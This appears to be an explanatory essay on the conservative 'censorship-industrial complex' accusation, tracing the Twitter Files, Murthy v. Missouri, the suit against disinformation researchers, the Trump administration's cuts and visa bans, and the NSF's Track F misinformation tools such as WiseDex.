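The accusation that researchers and officials had censored conservatives spread well beyond the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). From 2022, critics brought it to Congress and the federal courts, and in 2025 some of them joined the government and based policy on it. Later in this period, researchers made a similar accusation against the critics in court.

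### A cancelled board and a new phrase

In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false information. It explained little about what the board would do, and the name alarmed people who already suspected the government of policing speech. By The Washington Post's count, 70% of Fox News's segments in the following week covered the board or its director, Nina Jankowicz, who had worked against Russian propaganda in Eastern Europe. Jankowicz received death threats and resigned three weeks after the launch. The board never met, and the department abolished it that August.

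After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave several writers, including Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, access to the company's internal documents. Their reports, the "Twitter Files", began to appear that December. They described employees arguing over the Hunter Biden laptop story, FBI agents sending lists of accounts for Twitter to review, and hidden limits on how far some users' posts could spread. One of those users was Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who opposed Covid-19 lockdowns. Taibbi also reported that in 2020 Twitter had acted on requests from both Trump's White House and Biden's campaign, though he thought its mostly liberal staff gave Democrats more ways to complain. The files are good evidence that Twitter moderated less openly than it claimed and that officials contacted it often, but weaker evidence that Twitter felt it had to obey them.

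In a February 2023 article, Margot Cleveland, a writer for the conservative outlet The Federalist, popularised the term "censorship-industrial complex" for what critics believed was an alliance of government, universities, technology companies, non-profits and news organisations that silenced speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. On 9 March Taibbi and Shellenberger testified to Jim Jordan's House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government.

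An investigation by Type Investigations and MIT Technology Review, published in August 2026, traced how the phrase spread. The reporters found nearly 30,000 posts on Twitter about a "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex" between September 2011 and March 2026, with a clear peak in the month of the hearing. One hundred sixty-eight accounts shared Cleveland's article, and a few weeks later one tweet sharing Taibbi's testimony got 40 million views. Of the 13,475 accounts that posted or reposted such material, 71% did so only once. The most prolific was Mike Benz, who had worked at the State Department for the last few months of Trump's first term and later started the Foundation for Freedom Online. He used one of the two phrases more than 440 times in just over three years.

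These counts are incomplete because X's search returns a limited number of results. The reporters also collected the timelines of people they already knew to be active on the subject, including Benz. Their data therefore support the claim that Benz posted more than other leading critics more strongly than the claim that he created the public's interest. In *How the 'Censorship-Industrial Complex' Narrative Went From Fringe to Trump Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Eileen Guo, one of the reporters, said that people who use the phrase often confuse legal censorship, which involves the government, with ordinary content moderation. That is often true, but the critics' best examples do involve the government.

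The critics' weaker examples could also have consequences. In 2022 the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) paid for *Cat Park*, an online game that teaches players how propaganda works by having them stir up opposition to a park for cats. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, obtained documents about the game. Benz's foundation used them to argue that the game trained young people to treat allegations of government corruption as fake news. Conservative sites and Russia's RT repeated the claim. House Republicans cited the foundation's reports when they demanded State Department records in 2023. Fox News used the game as an example of the GEC's work when Congress voted to end the centre's funding in late 2024, although only about 100,000 people had played it.

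### The critics' strongest evidence

The most persuasive case against the government concerns the Biden White House and Facebook in 2021, and it does not depend on games or on theories about a large network. In his Supreme Court dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, Alito (2024) made this case using the officials' own emails.

In March 2021 The Washington Post reported that Facebook was studying whether its users' posts discouraged vaccination. Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, then accused the company of "hiding the ball". Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser on Covid-19, told Facebook that the White House was considering its options. Facebook promised to reduce the spread of posts that made people hesitate to get vaccinated, and to remove groups, pages and accounts that mainly promoted sensational claims about vaccine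 risks. It also acknowledged that users' stories about their own experiences were often true.

In April Flaherty asked why Facebook had not removed a video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Facebook answered that the video did not break its rules and that the company would demote it instead. Flaherty twice reminded the company of its alleged part in the attack on the Capitol. In May the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned President Biden's support for antitrust enforcement. Later that month Facebook began to demote everything posted by people who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false. In July Biden said that platforms were "killing people".

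Alito argued that Facebook could feel threatened even if officials never stated a threat. The company depended on the legal protection of Section 230, feared an antitrust case that Zuckerberg had called "existential", and relied on American diplomats in disputes with European regulators. A president has far less power over a newspaper. Alito also cited a Facebook executive who said the company had banned claims that Covid-19 was man-made because it was under pressure "from the administration and others" to do more.

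Other parts of the same record support the government. Facebook rejected some requests, left the Carlson video up and told Slavitt that removing a meme about vaccine injuries would be a serious incursion on free expression. It had also removed some health misinformation since 2018, before Biden took office. Officials are entitled to criticise a company and try to persuade it, and the emails seldom link a specific demand to a specific punishment. Facebook tightened its policies while officials were pressing it, and the emails are strong evidence that the pressure was sustained. They are much weaker evidence of why Facebook removed any particular post, which was the question that decided the court case.

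### Missouri v. Biden

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration. The users included Bhattacharya, Jill Hines, who ran a Louisiana group opposed to Covid-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty ordered much of the federal government to stop urging platforms to suppress lawful speech while the case continued. He wrote that the allegations, if true, arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history".

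The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, applied this injunction to fewer officials but agreed that their pressure had probably suppressed millions of lawful posts. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023 and overturned it 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* on 26 June 2024.

The majority decided that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which is the right to bring a case in federal court. A person has standing if they have suffered or will soon suffer a real injury, the defendant caused it (a requirement called traceability), and a court order could remedy it. Suppose that a platform bans a certain claim in January and an official complains about such claims in March. If the platform removed Anna's post in February, the official could not have caused the removal. If it removed her post in April, it might have been responding to the official or applying its January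 rule, so Anna needs evidence that the complaint made the difference. If she wants an order about the future, as these plaintiffs did, she must also show that officials are likely to get her posts removed again.

The Supreme Court (2024) required the plaintiffs to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic. The Fifth Circuit had instead treated the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs as three groups and had attributed every moderation decision at least partly to the government. Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. Barrett thought Hines had the strongest evidence among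 the plaintiffs, but Facebook had begun to restrict her pages before officials sent most of their messages.

Alito thought that Hines's evidence was sufficient. He warned that future officials would learn from the decision that a coercive campaign can succeed if it is sophisticated enough. His objection has some force, because platforms rarely record why they removed a post, so an outsider may never be able to prove the reason. But if users didn't have to prove it, anyone with a deleted post could sue any official who had ever complained about the subject.

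In *Murthy*, the Court did not decide whether officials had censored anyone, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, complained that the justices had sidestepped the question. A few weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, they had already unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech. Defenders of the Biden administration sometimes treat *Murthy* as an acquittal, though the majority said that it had not reached the merits. The majority also described some of Doughty's findings as clearly erroneous, yet critics sometimes cite the lower courts' findings as established fact.

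The case then returned to Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs seek more evidence that they had standing. After Trump took office in January 2025, the government's lawyers were defending against a suit whose main accusation the president had endorsed. Bhattacharya withdrew in April 2025 because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing. Another plaintiff, Martin Kulldorff, left in March 2026 after taking a post in the agency's parent department.

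The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. For ten years, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening five platforms with punishment to make them suppress lawful speech. It also bars them from dictating or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. All three may still send platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

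The decree is much narrower than the 2023 injunction. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts and, for the two states, only those made in an official capacity. If an agency violates the decree, the court can do little more than order it to withdraw the offending statement. The decree also does not restrict White House staff, whose emails were the main evidence in Alito's dissent.

Senator Eric Schmitt, who had started the case as Missouri's attorney general, claimed a larger victory than the decree supports. The subtitle of his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) states that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. The decree quotes Trump's accusation of censorship, but it also states that the agreement is not evidence or an admission on any question of fact or law. By the time of the settlement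 both sides wanted the same outcome, so no trial tested the accusation.

### The suit against the researchers

In May 2023, America First Legal filed a second case for Hines and Hoft, *Hines v. Stamos*, against people and organisations that had run the EIP and its successor on vaccine rumours, the Virality Project. The defendants included Alex Stamos, Renée DiResta, Stanford University, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council. The plaintiffs sought damages for a class they estimated at millions of people. They had to argue that the researchers had conspired with the government in order to bring First Amendment claims against private defendants.

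In December 2024 Doughty refused to dismiss the case and allowed discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. America First Legal called the ruling a victory in its case against what it described as a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

The evidence did not support the claim, and Doughty dismissed the suit on 1 July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. DiResta's *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) quotes his conclusion that discovery had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for believing that the projects had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. Only one ticket in the history of both projects contained material from Hines. An outsider had sent the EIP a list of pages that included hers, and an analyst found nothing about elections in it and marked it out of scope. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation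 Researchers Dismissed* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar". Facebook had restricted her group under its own policy on inauthentic behaviour.

Hoft had a better case, because 19 tickets contained material from his website and the EIP had sent some of them to platforms. But the platforms sometimes replied that the posts broke no rule, and on one ticket Facebook had applied a label hours before the EIP wrote to it. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, after the EIP had finished tracking the election, and discovery produced nothing that connected the suspension to the EIP's work.

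DiResta was a defendant, and Techdirt has long ridiculed the suit. Their accounts still deserve weight because the ruling they quote came from the judge who had been most receptive to the critics, after the critics had gained access to internal records. *Murthy* had left open what further evidence might show, and the evidence obtained in *Hines* did not help the plaintiffs.

However, the ruling covers only two plaintiffs. Platforms took visible action on about a third of the links in the EIP's tickets, and some users who posted those links may have lost posts or reach because of its reports. The court did not have to decide whether this happened or whether it would have been wrong. The plaintiffs in both lawsuits had to prove who caused a restriction, so neither case addressed whether platforms had treated conservatives more harshly than liberals for the same behaviour.

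Other plaintiffs met the same obstacle. Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* describes *Dressen v. Flaherty*, a similar suit against White House officials and defendants from Stanford. The judge ruled that evidence of past coercion was not enough, because the plaintiffs also had to show that officials were likely to coerce platforms again and that the platforms were likely to give in.

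### What the pressure did to research

The researchers won in court, but their legal costs were high. Jordan's subcommittee subpoenaed Stanford and other institutions in 2023 for records of their contacts with platforms and the government. Stanford spent millions of dollars on its legal defence, according to DiResta. Smaller groups had less to spend. In April 2023, congressional investigators began to examine the Global Disinformation Index, a London non-profit that rates news sites on their risk of carrying disinformation. Clare Melford, who runs it, told Type Investigations that a subpoena can be "financially crippling". X sued at least three organisations that had reported on or campaigned against hate speech on its platform, but courts have since dismissed those suits.

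Researchers faced harassment as well as legal costs. DiResta says that in his 2023 injunction ruling, Doughty four times attributed to her a statement she never made, about designing the EIP to get around legal limits on the government. News outlets repeated it and she received threats. She felt unable to correct the judge publicly because he was also hearing the case against her.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had led the EIP, lost most of its staff and leaders by mid-2024. DiResta says she lost her job because of the attacks and that Stanford closed the Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure together. In June 2024 Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure. It said the Observatory's founding grants were running out and its work on child safety would continue. Both explanations could be true, since donors may avoid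 a research group that attracts lawsuits. A federal judge in another case later attributed the Observatory's end to the congressional inquiry, document demands and private litigation, though nobody had asked him to rule on the point.

Congress had a legitimate interest in the agencies' dealings with these groups. By publishing the EIP's tickets, the committee also let outsiders check the evidence for themselves, and that evidence often favoured the researchers. But the process was burdensome even for people who had done nothing unlawful, and it discouraged others from similar work.

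Companies as well as politicians put pressure on researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and campaigners, began in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers abandon a study of disinformation on its service. By 2026 the coalition was fighting the US government instead, and had about 500 members in 47 countries.

### The executive order and its effects

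Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and the same day signed an order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It stated as fact that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights" by pressuring social media companies, a question the Supreme Court had left undecided in *Murthy*. It told the attorney general to investigate the federal government's conduct over the previous four years and recommend remedies. Another order that month asked officials to propose measures against foreign nationals who undermined Americans' constitutional rights.

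In April 2025 the State Department closed the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Hub, which had taken over the GEC's work on foreign propaganda. Darren Beattie, the acting under secretary for public diplomacy, told the staff about the closure at a meeting called with half an hour's notice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it in an interview with Benz and said the department had ended "government-sponsored censorship". Benz later became a temporary government employee at what remained of the aid agency USAID, which he had long accused of financing censorship.

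James Rubin, a former head of the GEC, called the closure a "unilateral disarmament" that would help China, Russia and Iran. His description fits the hub, which tracked foreign propaganda, better than Rubio's does. Rubio could point to the ticket about the Sunrise Movement videos, in which a GEC analyst passed material involving Americans to the EIP. That might have justified stricter rules on contact with domestic groups, but it is a weak reason to stop monitoring foreign governments. In summer 2025, someone used AI to impersonate Rubio in messages to lawmakers and diplomats. A former employee pointed out that the department had already dismissed the staff who worked on such deceptions.

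The administration also cut research funding. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, announced that it would stop supporting work to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' protected speech. Within a few weeks it had terminated more than 1,000 grants. That total covers all subjects, including many grants on diversity in science, so the number of cancelled misinformation studies was much smaller. The cuts still affected research that never dealt with individual users' posts, as well as what remained of Track F, an NSF programme that had funded tools to help people judge information.

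The policy treats misinformation research as a step towards suppressing speech. Some of this research does have that use, since a platform can adopt a classifier built at a university. But studies of who believes false headlines, including those that found liberals and conservatives equally biased, do not restrict anyone's speech. Ending grants also differs legally from banning research. The government has wide discretion over what it funds, and a scientist without a grant may still publish, but often lacks the means to do the research.

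### Visa bans

The order on foreign nationals led to more direct penalties. On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced that the State Department would refuse visas to foreign officials responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. The internal memorandum behind the policy gave examples of this censorship, including threats to arrest people for posting on American platforms and fines on companies that refused to remove content. In July the department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues.

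The policy expanded in December, when the State Department told consular officers in a cable to search visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, "trust and safety" and work against misinformation. Officers were to seek grounds for refusing anyone who had done such work. On 5 December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for breaking transparency rules. On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the United States, saying they had led efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed.

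The five were:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in a 2024 letter about penalties under European law
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes reports on hate and disinformation and presses advertisers to respond
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity that helps people targeted by online abuse

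Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio had found him deportable four days earlier. A court in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The coalition, whose members included Ahmed's and Melford's organisations, sued on 9 March 2026. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the visa policy on 14 July while the case continued. He concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating between viewpoints, because foreigners risked losing their visas for advocating more moderation but not for advocating less.

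The government contested standing here too, arguing that any harm came from members' own decisions to withdraw, based on fears they could not substantiate. Boasberg found that the coalition itself had been harmed. Foreign members had refused to put their names to its annual report, and some stayed away from its Berlin meeting in case they could not re-enter the United States. It had suspended its American events and planned to hold two summits instead of one, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

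The causal link was clearer here than in *Murthy*, where Facebook had its own reasons to demote vaccine posts and might have done so without the officials' emails. Here, the coalition's members withdrew after the government had punished the leaders of two member organisations and warned others to "reverse course".

Boasberg also had to decide whom the policy covered. Government counsel said it applied only to people who helped foreign governments censor, and that someone who merely argued for moderation had "nothing to fear". Boasberg asked how that description fitted the private campaigners among the five. Counsel could not connect them to any foreign government's power and said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases. Boasberg replied that officials could not publicise the five as examples and then disown them.

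To suspend the whole policy, Boasberg had to compare its lawful uses with its unlawful ones. He accepted that the government may exclude foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans, and that this covered the action against the Brazilian justice. Breton was a closer case, because he had written to Musk as a commissioner. Boasberg weighed these cases against those of the four individuals besides Breton and the December cable, which applied to every covered visa applicant who had worked in the field. He did not rule on whether the government could exclude or deport any of the five individually.

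### The charge of censorship, reversed

Opponents of the new policy now make much the same accusation of censorship that conservatives made against the Biden administration. Jankowicz told Type Investigations that people who had accused others of censorship were now practising it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says State Department Memo Confirms Unbounded Scope*, a statement from the coalition's lawyers, calls it "doublespeak" to defend free speech by excluding people for lawful research. The institute's later *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* adds that some researchers have narrowed or stopped their work.

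In another example, Attorney General Pam Bondi said in October 2025 that the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. The administration said the app endangered officers. Like the 2021 emails to Facebook, the demand raises the legal question of whether the company acted because it agreed or because it feared the consequences of refusing. The consent decree covers neither the Justice Department nor app stores, so it would not have applied to Apple's decision.

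The administration says it is protecting Americans' speech from people who suppress it. White House spokesman Kush Desai told The Daily Signal that no president or movement had experienced more censorship in recent years than Trump and his supporters, and that the administration would ensure nobody infringed Americans' First Amendment rights again. Government lawyers said in court that the visa policy penalises conduct, not opinions, and that judges should defer to the executive on immigration and foreign affairs. The State Department responded to the coalition's suit by saying that a visa is a privilege, not a right, according to Particle News' *Tech researchers sue US over visa policy targeting anti-disinformation work*.

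The argument about privilege is strongest for people who have never entered the country, because the government has wide power to exclude them. It is weaker for Ahmed, who already had permanent residence, and it does not address the effect on American members who lose their foreign colleagues. The argument about foreign censorship depends on how much censorship there is. Type Investigations reports that in 2025 Vice President JD Vance asked a State Department team for examples of European governments suppressing speech on social media. A former official said the team found fewer than ten posts removed from X, all connected with police investigations into violent extremism. Vance's office pointed to his earlier denial that he had ordered such a report.

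## 2024: AI tools against misinformation become a political target

Critics were attacking the research programme Track F well before the funding cuts of 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it in 2021 to fund tools against false information online. In February 2024 the staff of Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee published a report that called some of these tools AI-powered censorship. Earlier complaints had mostly concerned what researchers did about people's posts, but the staff also objected to how the researchers saw the public. They wrote that the researchers thought conservatives, minorities and veterans were especially unable to tell fact from fiction.

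### Twelve teams and $39 million

Track F was part of the Convergence Accelerator, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that helps researchers turn their findings into products. In its call for proposals, the NSF wrote that misinformation endangered the communication systems people use to find work, study and assess security threats. *NSF invests $21 million to tackle 2 complex societal challenges* announced the winners in September 2021. Twenty-eight teams shared the money, which comes to $750,000 each, with sixteen working on the ocean economy and twelve on Track F.

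The twelve teams had nine months to build a first version, find partners and prepare a pitch for more money. Six then received about $5 million each for a second phase, bringing the total to roughly $39 million. The Washington Times (2024) reported that House investigators put spending at nearly $40 million for AI tools that could censor faster than people can. That description does not fit every project. According to the University of Washington's *‘Co-Designing for Trust’ team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022), one of the six continuing teams was to spend its $5 million expanding a series of community workshops in Texas and Washington state.

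The committee concentrated on four projects that had received about $13 million between them:

| Project | Led by | NSF funding | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseDex | University of Michigan | $750,000 | Platforms' moderators |
| Search Lit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $750,000 | Students and other learners |
| CourseCorrect | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $5.75 million | Journalists |
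| Co-Insights | Meedan, a technology non-profit | $5.75 million | Fact-checkers and community groups |

### How the four projects were meant to work

WiseDex came closest to what the committee described. Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan led the project, with partners that included TrustLab, a company that sells moderation services to platforms. The team explained its plan in its second-phase application, WiseDex's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*. Platforms had rules against harmful falsehoods but missed many posts that broke them, especially in languages other than English. In one sample, Facebook had failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English and 70% in Spanish. Moderators usually ran keyword searches only for the few subjects that worried them at the time.

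WiseDex would have given moderators a large database of specific false claims, with search terms for each. The researchers illustrated the process with the claim that Covid-19 vaccines suppress the immune response. First, the project would collect fact-checks and suspicious posts on many subjects. Workers paid for small online tasks would then use AI to group this material and state the claim. An expert would assemble arguments and evidence about whether it was misleading and harmful, and a jury of ordinary people would discuss them and decide. For politically divisive subjects, the jury would include Republicans and Democrats. Finally, workers and software would find search terms in several languages and examples of posts that did and did not make the claim.

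Each platform would choose the claims that broke its own rules, run the searches and send the results to its moderators. The jury would judge a claim once, and software would then help apply the verdict to every post that seemed to repeat it.

The researchers planned to draw election rumours from the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), and most of the rumours it tracked in 2020 had spread mainly on the right. Even if politically balanced juries had judged every claim fairly, the database could still have consisted mainly of claims popular on the right. Anyone could have appealed against a judgement by supplying missing evidence, which would have given some protection against errors in single cases but less against a lopsided choice of claims to judge.

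The team began with a different aim, and its first grant was for "Misinformation Judgments with Public Legitimacy". It surveyed two groups of Americans, one of 676 people and one of 660, about who should decide whether a post is misleading. Republicans trusted every kind of jury less than Democrats did, but they clearly preferred juries with members of both parties. Democrats thought such juries were no better than randomly chosen ones. The team changed its plans after interviews with people at technology companies showed that public legitimacy was not the companies' highest priority. The companies wanted help with new rumours and with the posts they were missing.

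Its interest in mixed panels had some support. Resnick also led a study in which liberal and conservative raters judged 374 news articles. According to the University of Michigan (2023), people made better and less biased judgements after searching the internet for evidence. A large panel that did this was likely to do better than a small panel of journalists.

CourseCorrect was meant to help journalists find where a false claim was spreading on social media, publish corrections there and measure whether the corrections worked. Its first subjects were vaccines and elections, which made it an obvious political target. Michael Wagner, who led the project, sent a fact sheet to The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities, stating that journalists "decide for themselves what topics they want to cover". If journalists used the tool as planned, they would publish more speech, but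 publicly funded software would help choose its audience.

Co-Insights built on Meedan's existing work abroad. More than two dozen fact-checking organisations used its software, in countries including India, Brazil and Kenya. Meedan also ran tiplines where people could send suspicious messages. The software compared each message with existing fact-checks, and the organisation decided whether to respond. For Track F, Meedan proposed similar cooperation between fact-checkers, activists and academics in "minority-led partnerships". The title of its first grant mentioned hate and abuse as well as misinformation. Critics had reason to worry about the project's scope on this point, because whether a post is hateful is often more of a political judgement than whether it is false.

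Search Lit was an MIT project to adapt existing lessons in judging online information for more people. It did not label, demote or remove posts, but the committee drew on it for its evidence that researchers looked down on conservatives.

### From a spending list to a House report

The campaign against Track F began in November 2022, when Mike Benz's Foundation for Freedom Online counted $38.8 million in NSF spending on research against misinformation since President Biden took office. On 19 February 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reported on Track F and linked to the NSF's videos about it. Jordan wrote to Wagner that August to ask for CourseCorrect's records and sent a subpoena in September. Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors* quotes Jordan's letter, which compared the grants to other agencies' efforts to "outsource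 censorship to third parties".

The committee published its staff report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, on 6 February 2024. Jordan held a hearing the same day and subpoenaed the NSF for more records. At the hearing, he quoted notes for the WiseDex team's first presentation to the NSF, in which the team offered a service to companies that wanted to pass hard decisions to outsiders "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship" (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024).

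The researchers used the word "censorship" themselves, so it is hard to blame their critics for repeating it. They may have meant it as a loose synonym for moderation, since their service would advise private companies on the companies' own rules. But companies may also welcome an outside body to blame for decisions they find too controversial to make themselves, and the original plan for publicly legitimate juries would have given them one.

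### What the researchers wrote about the public

In section III.B of the report, the committee's staff discussed the people the researchers thought needed help, relying heavily on Search Lit. The Search Lit researchers had written that "broad swaths of the public cannot effectively sort truth from fiction online" and had proposed tools for rural and indigenous communities, military veterans, older adults and military families. Jordan told the hearing that the message to an older veteran in "flyover country" was "you're too stupid to know what's true".

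Conservatives were not on that list, but they came up in a citation of Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist who published *Searching for Alternative Facts* in 2018. Tripodi had observed and interviewed members of Republican groups in Virginia. She found that they read original documents closely, including the Constitution and transcripts of Donald Trump's speeches, much as they read the Bible in study groups, partly because they distrusted journalists' summaries. They also checked claims on Google, but their search terms often came from conservative media and led them back to similar sources. At the time, for example, searching for news that American football's television ratings were "up" gave different results from searching for "down".

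Tripodi argued that these people already practised a kind of media literacy, and that even careful readers could get a one-sided picture because of how search engines respond to their questions. Search Lit's researchers used her work to describe people who regard the Bible and the Constitution as sacred and review primary sources instead of relying on expert consensus. Jordan said this "demeans" such people.

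The staff's summary goes beyond these documents. The phrase "broad swaths of the public" refers to people in general, not conservatives. The summary replaced Indigenous communities with "minorities" and left out the rural and older people on the same list, many of them white and conservative. It also treated a study of how members of a few Republican groups check the news as evidence of a belief that conservatives are especially unable to tell fact from fiction.

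The summary also turns concern about misinformation campaigns into a claim about mental ability. A group can need help because it is often targeted, not because its members are easily fooled. For example, teaching veterans to spot impostor pages would not imply that they are stupid. In 2017 Facebook took down a page run from Bulgaria that imitated Vietnam Veterans of America, a real organisation.

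Press coverage moved further from the originals, and with each retelling a general statement about the public came closer to an insult aimed at one party. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) attributed the sentence about "broad swaths of the public" to the 2018 study, though it comes from the later grant proposal, and described the study's author as one of MIT's researchers. It also reported emails in which researchers worried that "Republicans" were more likely to fall for misinformation.

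Still, some of the original language is condescending. The claim that large parts of the public "cannot" tell truth from fiction goes too far, because experiments in 40 countries found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news. Naming older adults as a group in need is also questionable. They share more false news than younger people, but Sultan and colleagues later found that they judge headlines better.

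Choosing between primary sources and expert consensus is also difficult. Teachers of online research have good reason to recommend checking what others say about a source, because a document can look authoritative and still mislead. But people may have sound reasons to distrust experts, as Facebook's abandoned rule on the origin of Covid-19 shows. A course that treats deferring to experts as normal and reading independently as a problem will not appeal to the people in Tripodi's study, even if its techniques are useful.

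Jordan also attributed the proposal's view to the NSF, telling people who read primary sources that "you're the problem, according to the National Science Foundation". But researchers applying for a grant wrote the proposal. The NSF funded Search Lit's first phase, so it is fair to ask the agency to defend that choice, but it did not give the project a second-phase grant.

### The agency, the researchers and the Democrats reply

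A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the NSF "does not engage in censorship" and plays no part in deciding what content is allowed. The agency said it funded research to help policymakers make informed decisions about communications technology. This answers the charge that the NSF removed posts, but not the question of whether a public agency should pay for software designed to help companies remove them.

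The NSF's answer to a second charge, that it tried to conceal the programme, is weaker. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Emails Show How Biden Officials Considered Covering Up Censorship Activities* reports that, the day after the foundation's February 2023 story, an NSF programme manager wrote that he would see about taking down the Track F videos or locking the page. Staff also drafted a media strategy and considered a list of conservative outlets to avoid. The NSF replied that it had never tried to conceal the programme, and that staff had written the strategy against its official policy and without its leaders' knowledge. That may clear the leaders, but the manager's email shows that at least one official wanted to make public material harder to find after critics had noticed it.

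House Democrats defended the researchers mainly by attacking the investigation. In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), the three senior Democrats on the relevant science panels said that the researchers, some of them students, had received death threats. They compared the investigation to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists, urged the NSF to keep funding the work, and wrote that Republicans saw the research as a threat to "the right-wing disinformation machine".

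Threats against students are serious whatever the merits of their project. The statement did not discuss the quotations from WiseDex or Search Lit, and that last phrase would have given some confirmation to a conservative who suspected that the research was aimed at the right. At the hearing, Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that it was the sixth hearing under the same title. She spent most of her opening statement on Trump's plans for a second term.

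### The argument about scale

Jordan warned more broadly that AI could "censor in real time and at scale". The EIP needed about 120 analysts to produce tickets containing 4,832 links during the 2020 election, whereas software can compare every new post on a platform with a list of claims. A mistaken entry could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed, and if the list came mostly from one side's rumours, most of the mistakes would affect that side.

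The figures in the WiseDex plan show that this was possible in principle. In a short project summary, the WiseDex team promised profiles of 400 claims in the first year and another 1,000 in the second. If a search for each claim turned up 1,000 posts, platforms would have 1.4 million to consider, about 290 times the EIP's total. The researchers would accept a search term if as few as 10% of the posts it found made the claim. At that minimum, 140,000 of the 1.4 million posts would make the claims and the rest would be false alarms.

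Because the results were so imprecise, human reviewers were essential, and the researchers planned for them. They wrote that enforcing rules too broadly damages users' trust, and they intended to ask the public how many wrongly flagged posts it would tolerate to catch more false ones. But the same proposal described a second service that would process some or all of a platform's posts and return the closest matching claims, with a confidence score for each. The design did not require a person to review posts first, so a company could have set a score above which its software acted automatically.

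The team compared its database to one that technology companies use to recognise terrorist images, and informally called WiseDex "GIFCT for misinfo", after the industry body that maintains the terrorist-image database. The comparison supports the critics more than the team may have intended, because a copied image can be recognised by its digital fingerprint, while the same words about a vaccine may assert a claim, deny it or mock it. The researchers acknowledged that matching claims was harder, so they planned to train reviewers on examples with explanations.

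The project summary also invited inquiries from government agencies that came across claims worth adding, and critics could have made more of this. An agency could have proposed a claim, and a platform could have ended up restricting posts that made it. An expert and a jury would have stood between the agency and the platform, so the agency would not have been ordering removals. But after the dispute over the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's part in the EIP, the offer was risky.

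None of this happened. The NSF turned down the application for a second phase of WiseDex, the project that best fitted the accusation. The team had planned to produce all its software in that phase. According to its archived website, the project ended in 2023, before the committee published its report. Six potential customers, including two very large platforms, had expressed interest in testing the tool for moderators, but the team never finished it.

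The other three did not work as automated censors. By February 2024, journalists were using CourseCorrect to promote fact-checks about food safety. Search Lit taught people to recognise misinformation. Meedan had provided earlier software for WhatsApp's fact-checking programme, but that software helped people outside the company answer questions about messages. There is no public evidence that any platform used one of the four Track F tools to remove or demote posts.

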